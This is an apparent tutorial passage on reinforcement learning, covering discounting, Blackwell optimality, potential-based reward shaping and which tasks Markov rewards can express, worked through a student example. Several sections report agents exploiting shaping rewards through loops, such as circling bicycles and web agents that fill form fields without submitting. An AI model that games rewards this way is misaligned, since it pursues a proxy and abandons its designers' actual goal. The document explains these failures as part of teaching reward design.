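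The choice of simulated student matters too. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor learned from a reward that combined a measure based on a trained student simulator with scores for factual grounding and teaching style. People rated it higher on all three measures than both a tutor without reinforcement learning and one trained with the language model GPT-5.4 playing the student. People rated only the tutoring, so the results don't establish how much anyone's chess improved.

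### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

If no discount factor seems right, a designer can look for a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. Under a fixed policy, the value of a state is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Two such functions are either identical or cross a finite number of times, and a finite problem has finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. There is therefore a last crossing below γ = 1, and the policies that are best just above it remain best for every larger γ below 1.

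*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the same argument divides the discount factors into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The workshop robot has three segments. It sells the part rough when γ is below 2/3, polishes it when γ is between 2/3 and about 0.884, and waits forever above that. Waiting is therefore Blackwell optimal, although the designer wanted polished parts and waiting is the worst of the three behaviours. Blackwell optimality removes the arbitrary choice of γ but can't correct a bad reward.

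A Blackwell-optimal policy always maximises the long-run average reward per step, but a policy can maximise that average without being Blackwell optimal, because rewards over a finite time don't affect the average. In the student problem, passing the course and sleeping through it both average 0, since no rewards follow the end of the episode, but a Blackwell-optimal student passes.

Knowing that the last threshold exists doesn't reveal where it is, so a designer who picks a high γ can't be sure it is high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which an action with an immediate reward of 1 is optimal at every γ from 0.5 upwards, but another action ties with it at exactly γ = 0.75. A program that solves the problem at that value might return the wrong action. At every γ above 0.75, all optimal policies are also Blackwell optimal. They call this threshold the Blackwell discount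 factor, and use the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities to derive an upper bound on it that is below 1.

In bad cases, the Blackwell discount factor is extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the known bounds for MDPs and two-player games. It cites earlier examples with n states in which the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), has to be on the order of 2^(n/3), which is about a million for 60 states. For some methods that learn without knowing the transition probabilities, the work grows with the cube of this horizon, so a horizon ten times as long can take a thousand times as much work. These are worst cases, and in the student problem any γ above 0.401 is enough. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states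 can push the Blackwell discount factor very high for the whole problem, and suggests that discount factors could vary from state to state.

### When a shorter horizon gives better results

So far, the agent has known the true probabilities. An agent that estimates them from data may do better if it plans with a shorter horizon than the designer uses to judge it. In the tutoring example, suppose the designer judges the program at γ = 0.99. The program has tried five hard items and one led to mastery, so it estimates the chance at 20%. If the true chance is only 2%, giving hard items is worth 73 and giving easy items is worth 90. A program that plans with γ = 0.99 gives hard items and loses 17, while one that plans with γ = 0.9 gives easy items and loses nothing. If the true chance is 20%, planning with γ = 0.9 loses only 1.9.

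Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as a form of overfitting. Fix the rewards and consider every possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, only one policy can be optimal (unless there are ties), because only the immediate rewards matter. As γ rises, the set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks, and a planner with more policies to choose from is more likely to pick one that suits the errors in its data. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ instead of the true γ_eval is at most

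(γ_eval − γ)R_max / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max/(1−γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from being too short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the loss from errors in the data. It grows with γ, and quadrupling the data halves it. The best γ is usually an intermediate value, and it rises as data accumulates.

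They tested this on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. The agents estimated each problem from between 5 and 50 short runs of random behaviour, then planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Although the evaluation used γ = 0.99, the best planning value averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and rose with more data. No fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed value each time. The random problems had plenty of rewards and no long path to a distant goal, so these low values may not suit other tasks.

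The layout of the rewards also matters, as Samiei and colleagues found with a foraging task. Their agent collected 40 rewards of 1 each, in two clusters of 20 on a grid, and learned from experience without estimating probabilities. They tried ten discount factors and measured total undiscounted reward. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were tightly clustered and about 32 when they were more dispersed. Cutting the number of rewards per cluster from 20 to 2 also favoured longer horizons. In a different task with a large, time-limited reward of 36 and eight small ones, the best horizon was 128 steps. An undiscounted agent wasn't the best learner in any of these tasks, even though it would have been optimising exactly what they measured.

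### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

Language models that work through a problem before answering produce text in small units called tokens, and each token takes time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat each token as a step towards a correct answer, which pays 1. If a model answers correctly with probability p and takes L steps on average when it succeeds, its return for γ near 1 is approximately

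p(1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, provably has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers on average. When γ is too low, the model gives up accuracy for speed. Suppose a quick method takes two steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a slow method always succeeds and takes three or four steps with equal probability. The slow method has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.93.

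In practice they chose γ by trial, lowering it as far below 1 as they could without reducing training accuracy. They discounted only the reasoning, because discounting the whole response made models drop required formatting and even zeros from the ends of long numbers. The results below are for two sets of mathematics problems, with length in tokens.

| Problems and model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Length, undiscounted | Length, discounted |
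|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Larger models also gave shorter answers on harder problems. Their accuracy there mostly rose, though Phi-4's fell by about one percentage point on a set of olympiad problems. When Ayoub and colleagues lowered γ further for another small model, responses kept getting shorter and accuracy began to drop. The theory guarantees a safe range of discount factors just below 1 for any finite set of problems and policies, but its width depends on the model and the problems, and the designer still has to find it by experiment.

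## Can rewards for progress be added without distracting the agent?

At γ = 1, a student who goes from Class 3 to the pub loses an average of 1.6 points by repeating classes on her way back to Class 3. The round trip therefore loses points on average if the pub's reward, p, is below 1.6, and gains points if p is above 1.6. In the second case, the trip is a reward loop, a cycle of states that gives a net positive reward. She can repeat it forever, and without discounting the total grows without limit, so she never passes, however large the reward for passing.

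Discounting gives the loop a finite value, and the pass can then compete with it. The student is indifferent between passing now and going out once more when

p = 10 − γ(0.2v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.4 × 10)

Here v₁ = −2 − 2γ + 10γ² is the value of studying to the end from Class 1, and v₂ = −2 + 10γ is the value of doing so from Class 2.

| γ | Pub reward above which she never passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.45 |
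| 0.9 | 3.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.60 |

Patience makes this distraction stronger, although it also makes her study in Class 1. The pub delays the reward of 10 for passing, which is its main drawback for an impatient student. A patient student hardly minds the delay, so only having to repeat classes deters her from going.

With a pub reward of 4 and γ = 0.9, always going to the pub from Class 3 has an expected return of 15.3. The designer can make passing the better choice by lowering the pub reward below 3.11 or by raising the reward for passing above 15.3. At γ = 1, only lowering the pub reward works.

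### Agents that earned rewards for progress

Many designers add rewards for getting closer to the goal, because learning from a reward at the very end is slow. Adding extra rewards to guide the agent is called reward shaping, an idea that comes from animal training. *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University (Parr, 2024), describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A human trainer changes the rewards as the dog improves, but a fixed reward function keeps rewarding the first step.

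The best-known failure comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

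Parr describes the reward in the bicycle story as a reward for balancing, but Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a passage from the original paper that shows it was for progress. Parr's other example is a soccer robot with an extra reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to a row of four states with a goal at the end. Each move along the row, forward or backward, gives −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. If the designer adds 3 to each forward move along the row, a step forward and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the agent does better by moving back and forth forever than by collecting the 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 from each backward move, the round trip gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as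 with the original rewards.

### Paying for changes in potential

That repair works in general. Attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding such a reward preserves the optimal policies, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ.

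To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, discounting each in the usual way:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. The first term shrinks to zero in an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials. In a task that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of 0. In both cases, the extra rewards add −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy starting from s₀, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. The theorem therefore applies to good policies as well as the best ones, because a policy that was 2 points short of optimal is still 2 points short.

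An agent can receive a positive shaping reward on a single step even if it doesn't move. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common statement that a cycle earns no shaping reward. The proof rules out only a higher total return from looping. Suppose an agent stands still in a state with a potential of −1 at γ = 0.99. It receives an extra reward of −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 on every step, which over an endless wait comes to a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Walking to a goal with a potential of 0 also earns 1 in extra rewards, so waiting has no advantage.

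The formula needs its discount factor, which Parr notes people sometimes leave out. Suppose every state in the student problem has a potential of 100, except the end of the episode, which has 0. At γ = 0.9, the correct formula subtracts 10 on every step before the last and 100 on the last, so the discounted total is −100 whatever the student does. Without γ in the formula, she loses nothing until the last step and then loses 100. Passing from Class 3 is now worth −90, while going to the pub every time, at the original reward of 1, is worth −2.4, so she puts off passing forever.

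### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary to guarantee that extra rewards are harmless in every problem, but other extra rewards can be harmless in a particular one. For example, raising the pub reward from 1 to 1.5 is not a change in potential, because a night out can lead straight back to Class 3, and at γ = 1 a potential would add nothing for returning to the same state. The student still passes, because the average loss from repeating classes after the pub is 1.6, more than the 1.5 gained. But if the pub led to Classes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the average loss would be only 1.2, and a pub reward of 1.5 would create a reward loop.

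According to the theorem, any extra reward of another form fails in this way for some set of transitions and rewards. A designer who knows the problem well may be able to use a different form safely, but one who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't be sure that any other change is safe, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

When γ = 1, safety leads to potentials if extra rewards sum to zero around every loop and the agent can always return to its starting state. The agent can follow any two routes from the start to a state s with the same path back. Both loops sum to zero, so the two routes earn the same extra reward. That amount depends only on s and can serve as Φ(s).

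### Why the end of an episode needs a potential of zero

The proof leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where and when the episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that ignoring this term can make an agent choose the goal with the lower reward. In its example, one goal gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, entering the first goal gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

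An earlier fix by Grześ gave no extra reward on the final step. This only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before the two goals can also have different potentials. Setting Φ to 0 in the state where the episode stops does solve the problem, because the last step then cancels any extra reward the agent gained by reaching states with higher potential.

A single ending can also distract the agent when γ is below 1, because the leftover term rewards finishing early. Suppose the end of the student's episode has a potential of 100 and γ is 0.9. From Class 2, she can sleep and reach the end in one step, which adds 90, or study and pass, which takes two steps and adds 81. The 9-point difference outweighs the 7-point advantage that studying has without these additions, so she sleeps.

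Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that stop when time runs out. A state can then have a potential of 0 in an episode that ends there and its usual potential in an episode that passes through it.

### The student with the optimal values as potentials

The student problem shows how much a good potential can do. Let Φ be the optimal values at γ = 1, which are 6 for Class 1 and Facebook, 8 for Class 2, 10 for Class 3 and 0 for the end. The rewards become:

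| State | Action | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Study | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Class 1 | Facebook | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Facebook | Keep scrolling | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Facebook | Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 | Study | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Class 2 | Sleep | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Class 3 | Study | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Class 3 | Pub | +1 | −1.6 on average | −0.6 on average |

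Every best action now gives 0 and every other action gives less. A student who looks only at the next reward studies in all three classes and quits Facebook at once, because the immediate rewards now include long-term consequences. The pub's −0.6 is an average, though. A trip that ends back in Class 3 gives +1, so a student who has been lucky once may need a few more trips to learn that the pub is a bad idea.

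The theorem assumes that the formula and the student use the same γ, so it doesn't by itself explain why the myopic student does well. If both use γ = 0, the extra reward is −Φ(s) for every action in a state, and she still opens Facebook. The table works for her because the designer computed it at γ = 1, so its rewards already account for later payoffs. Since the best actions give 0 and the others give less on average, the same policy is optimal at every discount factor.

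To use the optimal values as the potential, the designer must solve the problem before writing the rewards, which leaves nothing to learn. In practice the potential is a guess, perhaps from a rough calculation or from a supervisor whose approval stands in for future value.

The guess can be crude. If Class 1 and Facebook have a potential of 0, Class 2 has k and Class 3 has 2k, again with γ = 1 in the formula, the myopic student makes every choice correctly for any k between 1 and 7.5. Below 1, the extra reward is too small to make her prefer studying to Facebook. Above 7.5, she loses so much potential by finishing that she prefers the pub. A student who doesn't discount future rewards will pass for any value of k.

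Ng and colleagues built their potentials from similar estimates. In one experiment, which Klassen describes, the agent had to cross a square grid from corner to corner with a reward of −1 per step. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They guessed that each attempt would bring the agent about 0.8 steps closer to the goal, so the potential was minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In another experiment, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags collected.

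A designer can also improve the guess during training. According to Bahrpeyma, the extra reward must then subtract the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and add the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived. The middle terms still cancel under this rule, but not if a program stores past steps and later updates only the new state's potential.

No potential can repair a mistake in the original rewards. With the pub reward at 4 and γ at 0.9, going out every time is worth 15.3 from Class 3 and passing is worth 10. If the designer gives Class 3 a potential of 100, the two values become −84.7 and −90. Going out is still worth 5.3 more, as it would be with any other potential. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the designer's objective unchanged, including any reward loop already in it.

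### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on such a learner as starting each estimate at the value of Φ for its state.

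Two students, Ann and Beth, are in Class 2, with γ = 1 and the optimal values as Φ. Ann gets the extra rewards and starts with all her estimates at 0. Beth gets only the original rewards and starts with each estimate equal to the potential of its state. Each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. Both first try sleeping. Ann gets −8 and lowers her estimate from 0 to −4, while Beth gets 0 and lowers hers from 8 to 4. Both then try studying. Ann gets 0, and Beth gets −2 and reaches Class 3, where her estimate is 10. These results match their current estimates for studying, 0 and 8, so neither estimate changes. Both now rate studying 4 points above sleeping. Their tables always differ by Φ, so they behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state.

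For a small problem, a designer can therefore skip the extra rewards and put the starting estimates directly in the table. The equivalence explains why a bad potential can slow learning even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wiewiora cites results on tasks where the agent must reach a goal as fast as possible. If the starting estimates are too low, finding the goal even once can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and actions are deterministic, the time grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to the others.

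Bahrpeyma warns against applying Wiewiora's equivalence result too broadly. Wiewiora proved it for agents that store their value estimates in a table, and it also holds for a few related methods. It need not hold for neural networks, which most modern agents use, because changing one estimate in a network changes many others.

### What shaping did to learning in two small mazes

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters for a neural-network agent. They used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one gap separates the agent from the goal on a nine-by-nine grid. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava replaces the wall, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. The map changes every episode. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, minus a penalty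 of up to 0.9 for taking longer, and the episode stops after 324 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven or five-by-five square of cells and has no memory. It learned with PPO, a common method that adjusts the policy directly, with γ = 0.99.

The experiments compared several extra rewards over 160 runs, with ten runs for each combination of reward, task and view. One reward used a potential equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Both potentials were scaled to −1 at the start. A third, the naive bonus, gave a reward for every reduction in straight-line distance and subtracted nothing when the distance grew. The main comparisons and tests were written down before the experiments were run, and every agent was tested on the original reward alone.

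The table shows the results on LavaCrossing. The learning score is the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training. Early deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| View | Extra reward | Learning score | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | None | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% |
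| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% |
| 7×7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% |
| 5×5 | None | 0.44 | 71% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 71% | 58.2% |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 89% | 43.0% |

The shortest-path potential helped with both views, though with the larger view its advantage over no shaping only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499). The unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit, and the straight line often leads into the lava.

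None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus, ten on each task, learned anything. The bonus contains the same distance information as the straight-line potential, but it creates a reward loop. An agent that steps towards the goal, turns round, steps back and turns round again uses six actions and collects up to 0.118. Repeating this forever at γ = 0.99 is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2, which is in the same range as the return for reaching the goal. In episodes that ran out of time, the agents collected undiscounted bonuses of between 11.0 and 11.5. Moving back and forth between two cells for 324 steps would have earned only about 6.4, so they must have found longer circuits with fewer turns, much like the bicycle's.

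The early deaths come from the rule that the end of an episode has a potential of 0. Both distance potentials are negative everywhere else, so any step that ends the episode raises the potential, including a step into lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava there gives an extra reward of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that walks on to the goal collects extra rewards with the same discounted sum of 0.5 and then gets the task reward as well, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training hasn't yet learned what follows the safe step, so it responds to the larger immediate reward.

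Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, to steer the agent away. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. The formula implies this, because a lower potential beside the lava makes the reward for the final step into it even larger.

Adding 1 to every potential except the terminal one would make the added reward for stepping into lava negative. It would do the same for stepping into the goal, which weakens the signal the agent is meant to follow. This shift was tried only on SimpleCrossing with the small view, to address a different problem. Three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and moved in loops, while all ten unshaped runs succeeded. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11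 to 2.14), because a negative potential adds a small reward for every step spent away from the goal. The shift turned that reward into a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

The straight-line potential also slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the small view, where the score fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The theorem still holds in all these cases, because it concerns which policy is best when all future rewards are counted. But PPO learns from single rewards and short sequences of them, which shaping changes a great deal. The experiments covered only two small tasks and one set of training settings, so they can't show how often such problems occur elsewhere.

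### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Language models that carry out long tasks, such as filling in forms on websites, face the same problem as the bicycle. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, warns that if a model earns points for filling in a field, it learns to fill in fields repeatedly and never submits the form. Both people and language models can create such loops without noticing when they write reward functions.

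One approach is to reward changes in progress. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that inspect images over many steps. Each task was split into subgoals, which a program checks, and Φ was defined as the share of subgoals the agent has established. The reward is the change in Φ, minus a penalty for errors, so an agent that loses a subgoal and regains it gets no net reward for doing so. The paper compared this with rewarding the level of Φ at every step. If there are ten subgoals, one that the agent completes at step 3 of 20 and keeps to the end then gives a reward of 0.1 eighteen times, while the final answer at step 20 gives 0.1 once. Rewarding changes raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points on 500 test episodes.

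This resembles the theorem's formula, but the final potential stays in the total, so an agent that finishes half the subgoals gets about half the reward. *Tev* (2026) also keeps the final potential when training agents on long workflows, and explains why. Its training method compares several attempts at the same task by their total reward. On hard tasks every attempt may fail. In one case all 192 attempts, in 24 groups, scored 0, and the method had nothing to learn from. Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero would add the same constant to every attempt's total. This protects the optimal policy, but it also leaves the attempts tied, so the extra reward is useless to a method that compares only totals.

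*Tev* therefore ranks failed attempts by how much of the workflow they completed, and gives up the guarantee. *What Broke & Why* instead recommends rewarding steps only when the agent reaches the real goal. This removes the incentive to collect points and stop, but gives no reward when every attempt in a group fails. Whether *Tev*'s choice is safe depends on how well its measure of progress matches the task. To check for distortion, *Tev* reports only the share of tasks that its agents complete under a strict test, and compares it with the share for agents trained on the final reward alone.

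## Can reward values be calculated from the behaviour that is wanted?

The examples so far start with the rewards and derive the best policy from them. A designer who already knows which policy they want can instead solve for rewards that make it optimal.

In the student example with γ = 0.9, the rewards are −2 for studying in Classes 1 and 2, −1 for using Facebook, and 0 for quitting Facebook or sleeping. The reward for passing, R, and the pub reward, p, are still to be chosen. The wanted policy is to study in every class and quit Facebook at once. With this policy, Class 3 is worth R, Class 2 is worth 0.9R − 2 and Class 1 is worth 0.81R − 3.8. The policy is optimal if the student can't gain by changing her action in any single state.

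In Class 2 the alternative is sleeping, which is worth 0, so studying is at least as good if

0.9R ≥ 2

In Class 3 the alternative is the pub. By the same calculation that gave the pub thresholds earlier, passing is at least as good if

p ≤ 0.17R + 1.40

The Facebook option adds no further restriction. She would open Facebook in Class 1 only if that class were worth less than −5.26, and the first condition already keeps the class's value at −2 or above.

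On a graph with R along the bottom and p up the side, the suitable rewards fill a wedge to the right of R = 2.22 and below a line that rises gently from p = 1.78 at the wedge's corner. The wedge extends without limit to the right and downwards. It contains the original rewards (R = 10, p = 1), as well as R = 3 with p = −5 and R = 100 with p = 18. The upper edge rises slowly because a student who goes out still expects to pass a little later. She loses only 17% of R through the delay, so each extra point for passing offsets only 0.17 points at the pub.

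If the penalty for studying, c, can also vary, the second condition becomes p ≤ 0.17R + 0.70c. A higher c makes the pub less tempting, because the student may have to repeat classes after going there. At R = 10, the designer could raise c from 2 to about 7 and the pub reward to 6.6. If c were higher still, she would rather stay on Facebook than start the course.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

With all eight rewards open, there is a simple recipe for every solution. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all the reward functions that leave a given set of actions optimal. In the student's case, choose any number Ψ for each of the four states as its value, and any positive gap for each wrong action. The right action then gets a reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the average Ψ of the states it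 leads to. The wrong action gets the same expression for its own next states, minus the gap. The original rewards correspond to these choices:

| State | Value Ψ | Gap between right and wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 4.30 | 1.82 |
| Class 2 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Class 3 | 10.00 | 2.11 |
| Facebook | 3.87 | 1.39 |

Changing the values while keeping the gaps is potential-based shaping. Changing the gaps alters how bad each mistake is, but not which action is best. If every value is 0 and every gap is 1, the reward is 0 for each right action and −1 for each wrong one, so the rewards only mark actions as right or wrong.

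The same freedom limits what an observer can learn about a student's rewards by watching her. If she always acts optimally, her choices show only that the gaps are positive. Skalse and colleagues also consider an agent that makes a mistake less often when the loss from it is larger. An observer who knows how sensitive the agent is to losses can then work out the size of each gap from how often the agent makes the corresponding mistake, but the values Ψ remain unknown.

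### Letting a computer solve the inequalities

The recipe covers a designer who wants one particular action in every state and can put a reward anywhere. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treat a more general problem. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The rewards must be Markov, so they can't depend on earlier steps. The task can take three forms:

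- A set of acceptable policies. Alice might accept any policy that passes the course, and reject the rest.
- An ordering of policies. She might rank passing directly above passing after some nights out, and both above falling asleep. She can leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning particular sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This lets her say that passing in three steps is best, but that reaching Class 3 by then is better than still being on Facebook.

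In all three cases the conditions are linear in the rewards. For a fixed policy, Alice can calculate how often Bob will take each action in each state, discounting later occasions. For a student who starts in Class 1 and always studies, the weights are 1 for studying in Class 1, 0.9 in Class 2 and 0.81 in Class 3. Her return is the sum of the rewards multiplied by these weights, −2 − 1.8 + 8.1 = 4.3. The requirement that one policy have a higher return than another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming, a standard method, can solve many of these together.

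The program requires all acceptable policies to have the same value from the starting state, and this value must exceed that of every unacceptable policy by at least a margin ε. It finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. The rewards are bounded because doubling them all would double the margin. Without a margin, the program could set every reward to 0, and all policies would tie. If the largest possible ε is 0, no suitable reward exists.

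The program doesn't have to compare every pair of policies. With 20 states and four actions, about a trillion policies assign one action to each state, but only 60 differ from a given policy in a single state. An acceptable policy only has to beat the neighbours of the acceptable set, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any other unacceptable policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in one state. The series has to pass through a neighbour before it enters the acceptable set, so a policy that beats all the neighbours also beats the policy the series started from.

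This is efficient only if the rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard when Alice must choose them from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, so no efficient general method is known.

The comparison uses only the value from the start, so Alice also has to be careful about states that Bob never reaches. A student who starts in Class 1 and always studies never reaches Facebook, so no reward can make "study, and quit Facebook if you are ever on it" better than "study, and keep scrolling if you are ever on it". Alice must accept both policies or drop the requirement.

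In one test, Abel and colleagues calculated rewards for a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways 35% of the time. They accepted only two very cautious policies. Both steer in a safe direction when next to the fire and rely on a slip to make progress. Agents trained on the calculated rewards learned one of the two. Agents trained on the usual rewards of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learned policies that differed slightly from these two on average, because those rewards make other policies optimal.

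### A task that no reward can express

Suppose the student may have exactly one night out in a term of two weekends, and it doesn't matter which. The state records only which weekend it is. The designer has four rewards to set, for going out or staying in on each weekend. Call them out₁, in₁, out₂ and in₂. The two acceptable plans have returns of out₁ + γin₂ and in₁ + γout₂. The two unacceptable ones, going out twice and never going out, have returns of out₁ + γout₂ and in₁ + γin₂. Both pairs have the same total:

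(out₁ + γin₂) + (in₁ + γout₂) = (out₁ + γout₂) + (in₁ + γin₂)

If both acceptable plans were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no choice of rewards works, because the task requires the value of going out on the second weekend to depend on what she did on the first, and the rewards don't allow this. The argument also covers longer terms, since the designer can pick any two weekends and suppose she stays in on all the others.

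Abel and colleagues use a two-state problem of this kind to prove that each of their three forms of task includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that can choose any direction but must always move in that direction, when the state records only its position.

Some tasks fail only because all acceptable policies are required to score equally. If the student must stay in on at least one weekend, three of the four plans are acceptable. By the same arithmetic as before, rewards that give those three the same score also give it to the fourth, going out twice. But a reward of 1 for each weekend in scores all three above going out twice, which is enough if the designer doesn't mind that staying in both times scores highest.

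These failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

The results bear on the "reward hypothesis", Richard Sutton's proposal that maximising a summed reward can represent every goal. The 2022 paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that the counterexamples concern rewards that are Markov over the same states, so a designer who can change the states can avoid them.

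### Adding memory to the state

The usual fix is to record in the state whether the student has already had her night out. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for the first night out, −1 for a second and 0 for staying in. At γ = 0.9, the return is 1 for going out only on the first weekend, 0.9 for going out only on the second, 0.1 for going out on both and 0 for never going out. A reward of 1.11 for a first night out on the second weekend would make the two acceptable plans equal.

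Memory also helps in the original student problem. Suppose we want the student to go to the pub once and then pass. With R = 10 and the same reward for every pub visit, she never goes if that reward is below 3.11 and never passes if it is above. At exactly 3.11, going to the pub forever is as good as going once and then passing. If the state records whether she has been to the pub, the reward can be 4 for the first visit and 1 for later ones. She then goes once and passes when she is next in Class 3.

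Adding one yes-or-no record to the state doubles the number of states, and adding ten multiplies it by 1,024. A reward machine limits this growth by tracking only a few stages of the task, with different rewards in each stage. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an agent with two states and two actions to prove that reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards cannot.

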